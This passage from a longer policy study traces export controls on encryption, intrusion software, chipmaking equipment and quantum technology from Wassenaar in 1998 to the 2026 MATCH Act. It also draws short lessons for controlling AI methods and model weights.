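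Individual companies are better evidence of harm than the total. In a 1998 report quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, a presidential advisory committee described Brokat, a German firm that had entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. About four years after its founding, Brokat had half of the European market. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British firm, sold a program that diverted traffic from a browser limited to 40 bits through its own 128-bit software. Foreign customers could therefore use an American browser and buy the stronger encryption from Baltimore.

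All of the eight leading foreign producers except Israel belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Those eight countries made nearly three quarters of the products, so a strict common rule could have covered most of the foreign supply if the members had wanted one.

### The Wassenaar decision of December 1998

Before 1998, the General Software Note, an exemption in the Wassenaar list, covered mass-market encryption software with keys of any length. A German company could export a 128-bit program under this exemption, while the United States still required its own companies to get licences.

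The American government spent two years trying to change this and wanted other countries to adopt key recovery too. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by an advocacy group opposed to encryption controls, recounts how the American envoy David Aaron travelled the world to argue for it. France and Britain supported the American position at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. Japan's trade ministry and the Scandinavian governments opposed it, and the OECD's 1997 guidelines left the choice to each government.

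Wassenaar's 33 members reached a compromise in Vienna on 3 December 1998. They replaced the software exemption with a Cryptography Note. The note applied to products that anyone could buy from stock and install without much help, and whose encryption the user could not easily change.

| Product | Before December 1998 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-market software, up to 64 bits | Exempt | Exempt |
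| Mass-market software, over 64 bits | Exempt | Controlled |
| Mass-market hardware, up to 64 bits | Controlled | Exempt |
| Other products, up to 56 bits | Controlled | Exempt |
| Other products, over 56 bits | Controlled | Controlled |

The members also moved encryption off the Sensitive List and ended the duty to report exports. They gave key recovery products no special treatment.

The US and German governments both presented the outcome as a victory. In a press release reprinted in USIS Washington File's *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998), the Commerce Department welcomed the end of "a significant loophole" for mass-market software. The German economics ministry announced that the members had relaxed export controls, and noted with satisfaction that "certain states" had failed to get their way on key recovery. Kuner's translation of the German text, *German Government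 Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998), takes "certain states" to mean the United States. Each government was right about some rows of the table. The Internet Architecture Board, a group of engineers that oversees internet technical standards, was concerned mainly with the second row, and said in its *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998) that it deplored the change.

National laws then diverged further. Canada and Germany indicated that they planned no strict new limits on mass-market software. Switzerland told the Electronic Privacy Information Center that its changes would be minor and that it would keep its permit process efficient to help Swiss exporters gain sales worldwide. France, long one of the strictest countries on the domestic use of encryption, announced in January 1999 that people could use it freely. The United States, by contrast, was still controlling mass-market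 products above 56 bits nearly a year after agreeing to a 64-bit limit, according to Shehadeh's *The Wassenaar Arrangement and Encryption Exports* (1999).

Downloads were the largest gap. The Arrangement did not require its members to control intangible transfers, so a company that needed a licence to ship a disk might be free to put the same program on its website. It also did not control software in the public domain. In May 1999 the American attorney general, Janet Reno, wrote to her German counterpart that distribution over the internet would "render Wassenaar's controls immaterial" unless governments dealt with it. An adviser at the German economics ministry replied that German policy was based on the free availability of encryption. The members did not agree on recommendations for intangible transfers until 2006.

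According to the German ministry, the new 64-bit limit would also expire after two years unless all the members renewed it. Removing a control from the list normally requires consensus, but any government could end this one by refusing to renew it. After October 2000 the members agreed to drop the limit. BIS's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) acknowledges that this effectively took mass-market encryption off the list.

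### Why the United States relaxed its rules

By then the United States had largely relaxed its own controls. In September 1999 the Clinton administration announced new rules, which it published on 14 January 2000. After a technical review, companies could export encryption of any strength to private users anywhere except embargoed or sanctioned destinations, and could sell ordinary retail products to foreign governments. Foreigners working for American companies in the United States could receive encryption technology under a licence exception, which removed most of the burden of the deemed export rule. The government kept the technical review, its reporting requirements and its power to license sales of more specialised products to foreign governments. In the 2000 fiscal year it refused 9 of 1,094 licence applications, according to the *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) of the Bureau of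 Export Administration, which later became BIS.

The 805 foreign products gave the government no legal reason to relax its controls. American export law normally requires officials to consider whether foreigners can buy the same thing elsewhere. In a 1996 order, President Clinton exempted encryption from this requirement, reasoning that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed. The bureau quoted that order again in its report for 2001.

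Foreign competition influenced policy through Congress instead. In the House of Representatives, the SAFE bill gathered 258 co-sponsors, a majority of the chamber. One provision would have obliged the government to permit an export if a comparable product was commercially available abroad without effective restrictions. A Senate bill, PROTECT, contained a similar test. Bob Goodlatte, who had introduced SAFE, called the September 1999 announcement a direct result of the bill's support. He had an obvious interest in taking the credit, two House committees had reported much stricter versions of his bill, and neither bill became law. Still, the administration had opposed both bills, and it conceded much of what they would have required. Foreign products were the industry's best argument, so nobody can cleanly separate their effect from that of lobbying. But the products alone had not been enough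 to change the policy. At the end of 1997 there were already 656 of them, and the United States was still pursuing key recovery.

The cause of one later change is clearer. In October 2000 the United States let companies export most encryption products and technology to any user in the European Union and eight other countries as soon as they had notified the government. The bureau explained that it did this to coordinate American policy with the EU's new regulations, so the United States was responding to more liberal rules abroad and not just to rival products.

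The court cases mattered most for source code. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one for the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program. The majority held that cryptographers use source code as a form of expression, and that the licensing system restrained it unconstitutionally because officials had almost unlimited discretion and faced no firm deadlines or court review. The majority also found the rules too closely integrated to strike down only the part on source code, so a final defeat could have voided the government's other encryption controls too.

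That ruling stood when the administration announced its new policy in September, but the court withdrew it two weeks later to rehear the case. Other judges had sided with the government, including one who rejected a challenge by the law professor Peter Junger in 1998. An appeals court revived Junger's case only in April 2000, after the new rules were out. Litigation was therefore a risk for the government, which probably helps explain why the final rules were more generous to source code than the first draft. In February 2000 the Commerce Department reportedly told Bernstein that he could post his code online. Pressure from industry and Congress is a more convincing explanation for the looser rules on commercial products such as browsers.

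### The intrusion software entry of 2013

The Wassenaar list inherited its encryption controls from COCOM. The controls on intrusion software, which gets past a computer's defences to take its data or change how it runs, were new and had a different purpose. According to joint comments by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, and other organisations (EFF, 2015), the French and British governments proposed them out of concern for human rights. Companies were selling such software to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

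In December 2013 the members listed the equipment and software that create, deliver or control intrusion software, along with the technology required to develop intrusion software. An operator's control console therefore needed a licence, as did the know-how for writing spyware. The members did not list the intrusion software itself, so a traveller whose phone secretly carries spyware is not exporting a listed item. A separate entry covered systems that monitor traffic across internet networks.

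That know-how was hard to control because, to repair a flaw, security researchers often have to show how an attacker would exploit it, and the explanation is also useful to attackers. The General Technology Note did little to separate the two uses, because a technique for breaking into a phone is peculiar to intrusion software whether a researcher or an attacker uses it.

### The American draft and the security researchers

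In May 2015 BIS published a draft rule in the Federal Register (2015) that would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. BIS said the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". It would have presumed refusal for anything that supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker does not yet know about, or rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence. It could also have asked applicants for the relevant source code. BIS would have reviewed favourably sales to American subsidiaries, to companies in close partner countries and to the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, though most of these sales would still have needed a licence.

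Many of the nearly 300 comments argued that the entry covered far more than its drafters had intended and would require licences for ordinary security work. The Christian Science Monitor's *The security industry files formal objections to Wassenaar proposal* reported objections from companies such as Cisco and Symantec. Academics also objected, including Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, who told BIS that the rule would directly affect his research and that its attempts at clarification had made the text neither narrower nor clearer. On the critics' reading, an American who found a flaw in a South Korean phone could need a licence before showing the manufacturer how an attack on it worked. The deemed export rule could also have required a licence to discuss the same attack with a foreign colleague in the United States.

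Privacy International, a British group that campaigns against surveillance, disagreed with the critics. Its *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) maintained that the controls did not restrict research into exploits, or their development or sale. BIS had issued a similar clarification in June. But the draft's reference to proprietary research makes the critics' fears look reasonable, and the government later agreed with them that the text itself needed changing.

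Britain had already applied the same Wassenaar text with much less trouble. EFF observed that the British version did not restrict reporting flaws, removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a device, or fuzzing (feeding a program random input to see whether it fails). The British and American versions differed mostly in the rules surrounding the control-list entry. For instance, Wassenaar's general notes exempt mass-market software, but the American draft would have withdrawn that exemption from the new items, as American law already did for encryption.

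### The text of 2017 and the American rule of 2021

The United States abandoned the draft and returned to Vienna to renegotiate the controls, which took two rounds, in 2016 and 2017. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes the three changes that the members published in December 2017. They narrowed the entry for equipment and software to "command and control" tools, excluded products that only deliver basic updates, and exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack. This last exemption depends on the purpose of the exchange rather than its content, so the same technical explanation may be exempt in a report to a manufacturer and controlled in a sale to an intelligence service.

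BIS put the new text into American law in October 2021, and it took effect in January 2022, just over eight years after the original decision. A licence exception allows exports to most countries. Companies still need a licence for government buyers in a long list of countries and for many private buyers in a shorter list that includes China, though exports to private recipients for reporting a flaw or responding to an incident generally don't need one. The exception also does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that somebody will use the item to break into a system without its owner's permission. BIS estimated the rule's effect from 980 shipments made in 2020 under older entries that the rule affected, of which 120 went to countries where the exception would not apply.

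### Italy and Hacking Team

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold governments a spying program called Galileo, which could read everything on a device and switch on its camera. According to Privacy International's *Hacking Team's Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*, the group wrote to the Italian authorities in March 2014, citing evidence that Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt were using the company's technology, and asked Italy to impose a catch-all control unilaterally.

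On 3 April 2015, six weeks before the American draft appeared, the Italian economic development ministry gave Hacking Team a single global licence. It allowed sales to 46 countries without further approval, according to Help Net Security's *Hacking Team's global export license revoked*. The countries included Australia, Canada and Japan, as well as Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan.

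The ministry revoked the licence at the end of March 2016, about a year after granting it. It cited "changed political circumstances" in some of the markets but named no country. The decision came during a diplomatic crisis with Egypt over the torture and murder in Cairo of Giulio Regeni, an Italian researcher, and Democracy Digest's *Hacking Team penalized for Regeni murder* linked the revocation to the murder. The company could still sell within the EU but had to apply for approval case by case elsewhere. Its spokesman said in *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016) that it expected to receive approvals.

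| Country and date | What exporters of intrusion tools needed |
|---|---|
| Italy, April 2015 | For Hacking Team, one licence for 46 countries |
| United States, draft of May 2015 | A licence for every country except Canada |
| Italy, from March 2016 | For Hacking Team, a separate approval for each sale outside the EU |
| United States, from January 2022 | No licence for most countries, but one for many government buyers and for many buyers in China and other listed countries |

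Wassenaar leaves licensing to each member, so the American draft and the Italian licence were both consistent with the 2013 text despite their different effects. The American draft would have required a firm that tested banks' defences to get a licence before sending its tools to London, while the Italian licence allowed a firm that sold spyware to governments to export it to Cairo without further approval. The listing did give Italy a licence to revoke, but Italy revoked it a year late, when its relations with one of the company's customers had broken down.

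### What carries over to AI know-how

Published AI research spreads much as encryption algorithms did, and a government that wanted to stop it would have to intervene before publication. In the United States, that would revive a constitutional question that the encryption cases never settled. The appeals court in Junger's case held that source code deserves protection as speech, but said that national security might outweigh that protection. Compared with source code, a method explained in plain English is more clearly speech, and model weights are less clearly so, because nobody writes them or reads them to learn an idea.

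A control on training methods would also run into the problem that security researchers raised in 2015, because people who study how a model can be made to misbehave, or who build a safer one, use many of the same techniques as its developers. Wassenaar's members took four years to exempt two legitimate uses of knowledge about intrusion, and for AI they would have to identify the legitimate uses of methods that hospitals, banks and universities all want.

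AI differs most from encryption in what developers need to put the knowledge to use. A programmer with an ordinary computer could turn a published encryption algorithm into a product, and 128-bit encryption took hardly more work to write than 40-bit. Training a leading AI model also takes scarce chips and a large, experienced team. A limit based on the computing power used in training would therefore separate developers with very different resources, which a limit on key length never did. It would become less effective over time, because more efficient methods would let developers build equally capable models below the limit.

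Finished models are closer to encryption software. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and anyone who downloads published weights avoids the expense of training. The Bureau of Export Administration admitted in 2001 that it was easier to enforce controls on proprietary encryption than on open-source encryption, and the same should hold for weights. But encryption vendors had to hand over the program to make a sale, whereas an AI company that keeps its weights private can sell access to the model from its own servers. Such a company would lose fewer customers under a control on weights alone than software makers lost under the encryption rules, so the control might also provoke less lobbying. A control that also covered remote access would not have this advantage.

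The number of suppliers also matters. Firms in 35 countries outside the United States were making encryption products by 1999, too many for any small group of governments to control. Far fewer countries have companies near the frontier of AI, although China is one of them. Fewer still can make the machines that produce the most advanced chips, so governments that could not agree on controlling know-how had far fewer suppliers to control in hardware.

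## The American, Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment

So few companies make chipmaking equipment that three governments could negotiate controls on it in private. Of the five largest makers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. In January 2023 the three governments reached an unpublished agreement to keep some of the most advanced machines from China. By December 2026 the United States and the Netherlands were openly arguing over how far such controls should go, and Congress was considering a bill that would impose the American position on both allies.

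### Why three countries were enough

A factory makes a chip in layers. For each layer, a deposition machine lays down a thin film, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film. The factory repeats the cycle dozens of times, with cleaning and inspection in between. It needs every kind of machine, so a country that dominates the supply of one kind can hold up production.

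| Machine | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | None for advanced chips | ASML | Nikon, Canon |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research | ASM International | Tokyo Electron, Kokusai Electric |
| Etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials | None of note | Tokyo Electron |
| Inspection | KLA, Applied Materials | ASML | Hitachi High-Tech, Lasertec |

Chinese companies also make equipment for these steps. They are most competitive in etching and cleaning, and furthest behind in lithography. The United States could not block lithography exports to China without the Dutch and the Japanese, but it had leverage over ASML, whose machines use American parts, including light sources from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego.

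Much of the later argument was about older lithography machines, and a formula shows why. The finest pattern a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

R = k₁ × λ / NA

R is half the smallest distance at which lines can repeat, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. k₁ depends on the factory's process, and 0.3 is a realistic value. ASML's standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and have an NA of 0.33, which gives an R of about 12 nanometres. Immersion machines, the best of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) kind, use light of 193 nanometres and reach an NA of 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Their R is about 43 nanometres.

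ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, but a factory can print finer lines with an immersion machine by splitting one pattern over several exposures. This is slower and spoils more chips, and the machine must align each exposure very precisely with the last. Engineers call the remaining alignment error overlay, and governments later used it to decide which immersion machines to control. By 2023 SMIC was making processors of the 7-nanometre generation for Huawei's phones without EUV.

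### What the United States did alone in October 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS issued its rules without waiting for the allies. Suppliers needed a licence to send anything subject to the EAR, even ordinary items, to a Chinese factory that made logic chips of the 16-nanometre generation or finer, or memory chips beyond set limits. Americans also needed a licence to support such a factory, even if they worked for a foreign company. This bound them even when they supplied only know-how, which a list of machines can't cover, such as a field engineer's sense of why an etching machine is drifting. The American toolmakers pulled staff out of Chinese factories, and ASML told its American employees, but not its Dutch ones, to stop serving customers in China.

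Lam Research expected the American controls to reduce its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion. American companies feared that Tokyo Electron and other foreign competitors would fill the orders that American firms had to give up, a practice known as backfilling. China would then get its machines anyway, and the American companies would have less money for research. Officials knew of this risk, and one told reporters when the rules came out that they would become less effective over time if other countries did not join.

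### An agreement without a text

Officials from the three countries met in Washington on 27 January 2023, and Bloomberg reported that they had reached a deal. The governments published nothing, so outsiders know the deal's content from anonymous briefings, a statement by ASML and the laws that followed. ASML said it understood that the governments had moved towards an agreement on advanced chipmaking technology, including but not limited to advanced lithography.

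The later laws show what each ally was willing to do, but not what it had promised. When the United States later pressed the Dutch government to restrict servicing, nobody outside the talks could tell whether the Americans were asking the Dutch to keep a promise or to do something new.

The Dutch trade minister told parliament on 8 March 2023 that national controls were coming. A follow-up letter in April, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023), describes them as country-neutral. The lower house had requested the letter after a newspaper reported that China was warning the Dutch cabinet about ASML. Japan's trade ministry announced its own list of controlled equipment on 31 March and also denied that it was aimed at any one country. But it gave exporters a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions, excluding China.

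| In force | Government | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Licences for supplies to advanced Chinese chip factories and for help from Americans |
| 23 July 2023 | Japan | 23 items: 11 for deposition, 4 for lithography, 3 for etching, 3 for cleaning, 1 for heat treatment and 1 for inspection |
| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | Six kinds of equipment, including the newer immersion machines, with related software and technology |
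| November 2023 | United States | Some older immersion machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, even when shipped from the Netherlands |
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | Dutch licences for the same older machines |
| 8 September 2024 | Japan | Further items, including scanning electron microscopes |
| December 2024 | United States | Foreign-made equipment for China, with Japan and the Netherlands exempt |
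| April 2025 | Netherlands | More measuring and inspection equipment |

The item counts are a poor measure of how strict each country was. Japan's list is longer partly because Japanese firms make equipment for more steps of the chipmaking process, while the Dutch list needed to cover little beyond the products of ASML and ASM International.

### The bargaining between the allies

The Dutch government had its own reasons to act. A later letter in the same series, also published by the Tweede Kamer, lists avoiding unwanted strategic dependence and keeping Dutch technological leadership among the aims of its export controls. In the letter, export control is one instrument alongside investment screening and "knowledge security", the Dutch term for protecting research from unwanted transfer. These aims are broader than the American aim of holding back China's advanced chips, and they give the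 Dutch government a reason to protect ASML's income as well as its secrets.

Because the Dutch and Japanese rules do not name China, officials in both countries could approve one Chinese order and refuse another without changing the law. Leaving China unnamed also reduced the risk of open confrontation, but did not remove it. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their rules, China announced licensing requirements for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.

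The United States used jurisdiction over Dutch chipmaking machines to bargain for wider controls. In October 2023 it claimed authority over some of ASML's older immersion machines because they contained American parts. Its rule covered machines with an overlay of up to 2.4 nanometres, whereas the Dutch limit was 1.5. Less than a year later the Dutch government put the same machines under its own licences, which returned jurisdiction to the Netherlands and let ASML apply to The Hague instead of Washington.

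The December 2024 rule took the same approach on a larger scale. BIS extended American law to a wide range of foreign-made equipment going to China, then exempted shipments from more than thirty countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel got no exemption. Such an exemption rewards allies for having their own controls, but it is also a threat because Washington can withdraw it.

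### What remained open, and what China bought

American controls depended heavily on who would use a machine, while the Dutch and Japanese controls applied to listed types of machine. ASML and Tokyo Electron could therefore generally sell a machine that was not on their own country's list to an advanced Chinese factory that Lam Research could not supply.

China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, and reached 49 percent in early 2024. Some of the surge was stockpiling ahead of the new rules, but ASML explained that it was also delivering old Chinese orders that it had lacked the capacity to fill. Many of the machines went to factories making ordinary chips for cars and appliances. According to a parliamentary question reproduced by 1848, a Dutch site that follows parliament, China accounted for 33 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, and ASML expected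 about 20 percent in 2026.

An investigation by the House of Representatives' select committee on China found in October 2025 that Chinese buyers had spent $38 billion on equipment from the five largest makers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. The committee said that differences between national rules had let foreign toolmakers sell to Chinese companies that American firms could not supply. Those sales are evidence of backfilling, but they account for only part of the total. American firms were selling more to China too, and Lam Research earned about 42 percent of its revenue there in the year to June 2024. The largest gap was that all three governments still allowed sales of older equipment, which SMIC had shown could be used to make advanced chips.

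Servicing was the hardest difference to settle. A lithography machine needs spare parts, software updates and regular adjustment by specialists, so withdrawing service would gradually degrade machines that China already owns. The United States had kept its citizens out of advanced Chinese factories since 2022, and it pressed the Dutch to restrict ASML's non-American engineers. In 2024 members of the Dutch parliament asked about reports that the government might let licences for spare parts lapse. According to the records of the Tweede Kamer, the minister referred them to the policy of March 2023 and added only that the government could adjust it as technology changed.

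Dutch law controls parts more fully than it controls help from engineers. Parts and technical files on the control list need a licence, but European rules leave most face-to-face help uncontrolled. An engineer may therefore need no permission to show a Chinese technician how to restore a machine's overlay, provided that the engineer transfers no controlled document or part.

Employees have also taken know-how with them. ASML disclosed in February 2023 that a former employee in China had taken data about its proprietary technology, and said that this might have broken export control rules. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, partly with components from older ASML equipment. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic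 date for that. The export ban had kept ASML's EUV machines out of China, but it could not stop people who had helped build them from taking other jobs.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the first version would have banned sales of DUV lithography machines to all of China and named five Chinese chip companies in the statute. It would have given allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before the United States extended its own controls. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML, Nikon and Canon as the main targets. The advocacy group FDD Action endorses the bill in *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026) and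 says its purpose is to close the "allied gap".

On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a revised text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. Congress, 2026). It would give American officials 90 days to identify "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning equipment that no country of concern makes in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. They would negotiate with the allies in the meantime. After 240 days, or 300 with a single waiver, they would have to certify that every allied supplier had matched the American controls. If they could not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to equipment from the countries that fell short, for example by withdrawing their existing exemptions.

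Under the MATCH Act, the test is whether an ally's controls have "the same practical effect" as American ones, which includes how its officials treat applications. A Dutch licensing requirement would not be enough if officials then approved the orders. If an ally matched the American rules and later became more lenient, the United States would have to restore its own controls within 60 days of finding out. The Act would in effect give the United States alone the veto over allies' exports that each COCOM member once held.

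The committee's text would also control know-how by requiring a licence for servicing at advanced Chinese chip factories and at Chinese toolmakers. It defines servicing to include training, technical assistance, remote troubleshooting and sharing good maintenance practices, which would cover both the Dutch engineer and the Chinese technician. Existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of the South Korean memory makers, would mostly be exempt.

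The committee approved the bill the same day. Its chairman, Brian Mast, argued that China could not make its own chips without these tools and probably would not be able to for years (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers moved in July to add the bill and two other export control bills to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed for this on 3 December. By then the period for allies was reportedly back to 150 days, and ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than face an outright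 ban. Congress had not yet voted on the package.

### The Dutch and Japanese responses

The Dutch government first tried persuasion, and in June its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, met the American commerce secretary and members of Congress in Washington. The MATCH Act would stop all sales of immersion machines to China, while current rules restrict only some of them (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

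The Dutch government's tone hardened in November, once the bill's inclusion in the defence act made it likely to pass. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). His first priority was to get the bill out of the defence package, according to *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), a report on the same debate by the Chinese state agency Xinhua. He raised the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, where the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also expressed serious concerns. Two days later the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". Chinese state media have covered these remarks extensively, since a dispute between the allies suits Beijing.

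Dutch members of parliament wrote to Congress that Washington could damage the technological lead it wants to protect, according to the summary in The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). American companies made much the same complaint about their own sales in 2022. If ASML loses its Chinese income, it has less to spend on research, and Chinese toolmakers gain customers who can't buy elsewhere. Supporters of the bill can reply that China is funding its own toolmakers whatever the allies do, and that every immersion machine delivered in the meantime will print chips for many years. Both effects are real, and which is larger depends mostly on how soon China can make a good immersion machine of its own. Mast's estimate of "years" is too vague to settle that question.

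Japan has as much at stake in the bill, which would apply to Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon, but no comparable public campaign by the Japanese government was apparent by early December. In the spring, Dutch members of parliament had asked their government whether it was in talks with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A joint refusal would be harder for the United States to override than a Dutch one. Japan also has a reason to wait, because a rule that binds ASML as tightly as its Japanese competitors would hurt Japan less than a rule that binds only Japanese companies.

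### Whether AI methods could be controlled the same way

The MATCH Act's definition of a chokepoint is a useful test for AI. Chinese companies do not produce in volume any lithography machine comparable to ASML's, so the allies have something to withhold. But Chinese companies release AI models that are only some months behind American ones. A training method would pass the test only if it were new, important and unknown in China, and an official would have to establish this without being able to see what Chinese labs know.

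American leverage over the allies would also be weaker. Washington could offer the Dutch an exemption because it could plausibly claim authority over machines with many American parts. It has no such claim over a method that a Paris lab developed alone, so an exemption would be worth little to France. The United States might threaten to withhold chips from the lab instead, but that would punish an ally's AI industry to protect a secret.

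Training methods also have no real equivalent to servicing. The allies are still bargaining over servicing machines they sold years ago, but a training method needs no upkeep from its source. The closest equivalent is help from experienced staff, and the Shenzhen prototype shows how hard it is to keep such people from leaving.

That prototype also shows that a secret is harder to use when it requires specialized hardware. Even with former ASML engineers and parts from real machines, the team was still years from making chips, because an EUV machine also needs mirrors, lasers and thousands of other components that only a few suppliers can make well. By contrast, an AI lab that hires the right researcher needs computing power to use what that person knows. If it already has enough, it can start the next training run within weeks.

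## Matching national controls on quantum and chip technology since 2024

The equipment agreement involved three governments, but a larger group of American allies has since adopted matching controls on quantum computers, chip know-how and related items without publishing any agreement. These governments took proposals that Russia had blocked at Wassenaar and put them into national law, often in nearly the same words. Their controls are the closest thing so far to a working substitute for the Arrangement, and they cover know-how as well as goods.

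### From blocked proposals to national laws

When Russia vetoes a proposal, its supporters are left with a finished technical text, which each of them can adopt at home.

Spain was the first to introduce these national controls on quantum and chip technology, in 2023. France and the United Kingdom followed in early 2024, and Canada, Germany and Italy that summer. New control lists took effect in Australia and Japan in September. By 2 December 2024, the United States had also recognised controls in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Slovenia as equivalent to its own, at least for some items.

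The national lists draw on the same set of entries, which cover quantum computers and the low-temperature electronics used with them, some chipmaking machines, know-how for the newest kind of transistor and, in some countries, industrial 3D printers for metal. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024), American officials said that the controls had reached "broad technical agreement" among partners. The entry numbers also correspond, with quantum computers at 4A906 on the American list and 4A506 on the European one.

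The quantum entry shows how exactly the national lists match. It sets thresholds using the number of working qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and the error rate of a standard operation on two of them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) requires a licence for a machine with 34 to 99 qubits only if that error rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The limit rises in steps with the number of qubits, to 6 in 1,000 for machines with 1,100 to 1,999. Machines with 2,000 or more qubits need a licence whatever their error rate. The British, French and Canadian lists also start at 34 qubits, a number that four drafting offices are unlikely to have chosen independently.

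National lists differ more in which items they cover than in how they word the entries. Hogan Lovells counts seven EU states with national lists of this kind and notes that the lists may differ in language, legal form and substance. Several governments adopted the quantum entry but left out 3D printers, so the United States had to decide how to treat allies that matched only part of its list.

### The American rule of September 2024

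The legal basis of the American rule is section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security and to control their export. Officials must consider how far a technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would slow its spread.

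The section also directs the government to propose each such technology to the relevant multilateral regime. If the regime has not listed it within three years of the proposal, officials may reconsider whether to keep the unilateral control, but they do not have to drop it. BIS acknowledged this duty in *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), the text of the September rule, and cited the Act's policy statement that multilateral controls are the most effective. For chips and quantum computers, the relevant regime is Wassenaar, where Russia has a veto.

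The rule took effect on 6 September 2024. It created a new series of entries and required a licence to export the listed items to any country, including allies. This was unusually strict, since many American controls exempt close partners from the start.

BIS then created a licence exception for allies called Implemented Export Controls (IEC). An American company needs no licence to send an item to a country whose government has put equivalent controls on the same item. BIS judges equivalence item by item and publishes the results in a table outside the regulation, which incorporates a dated version of the table. To admit a country, BIS posts a new table and changes the date in the regulation, as it did in the October 2024 rule *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations*.

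BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) lists the following eligibility in its version of 2 December 2024. Related software and technology have their own rows in the original, which are mostly similar.

| Item | Eligible from 6 September 2024 | Added by 2 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers; scanning electron microscopes for chipmaking | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, UK | Denmark, Finland, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Slovenia |
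| Know-how for gate-all-around transistors | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, UK | Denmark, Finland, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Slovenia |
| Certain dry etching machines | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain, UK | Denmark, Finland, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Slovenia |
| Chips for very low temperatures | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, UK | Denmark, Finland, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Slovenia |
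| Low-noise amplifiers for quantum computers | Canada, Germany, Italy, UK | Finland, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway |
| Cryogenic coolers and wafer probers | Germany, Italy, UK | Finland, Netherlands, Norway |
| Metal 3D printers; EUV masks; enriched silicon and germanium | Italy, UK | Finland, Netherlands, Norway |

Of the fourteen countries in the table, only Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom qualify for everything. Eligibility closely follows national law. Japan, for example, had controlled etching machines since July 2023, so it qualified for those on the first day. It qualified for quantum computers on 17 September, nine days after its own new list took effect.

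Judging each item separately also produces some odd results. An American company could send Canada the know-how for making EUV masks, the plates whose patterns an EUV machine projects onto a chip, but it still needed a licence to send the masks.

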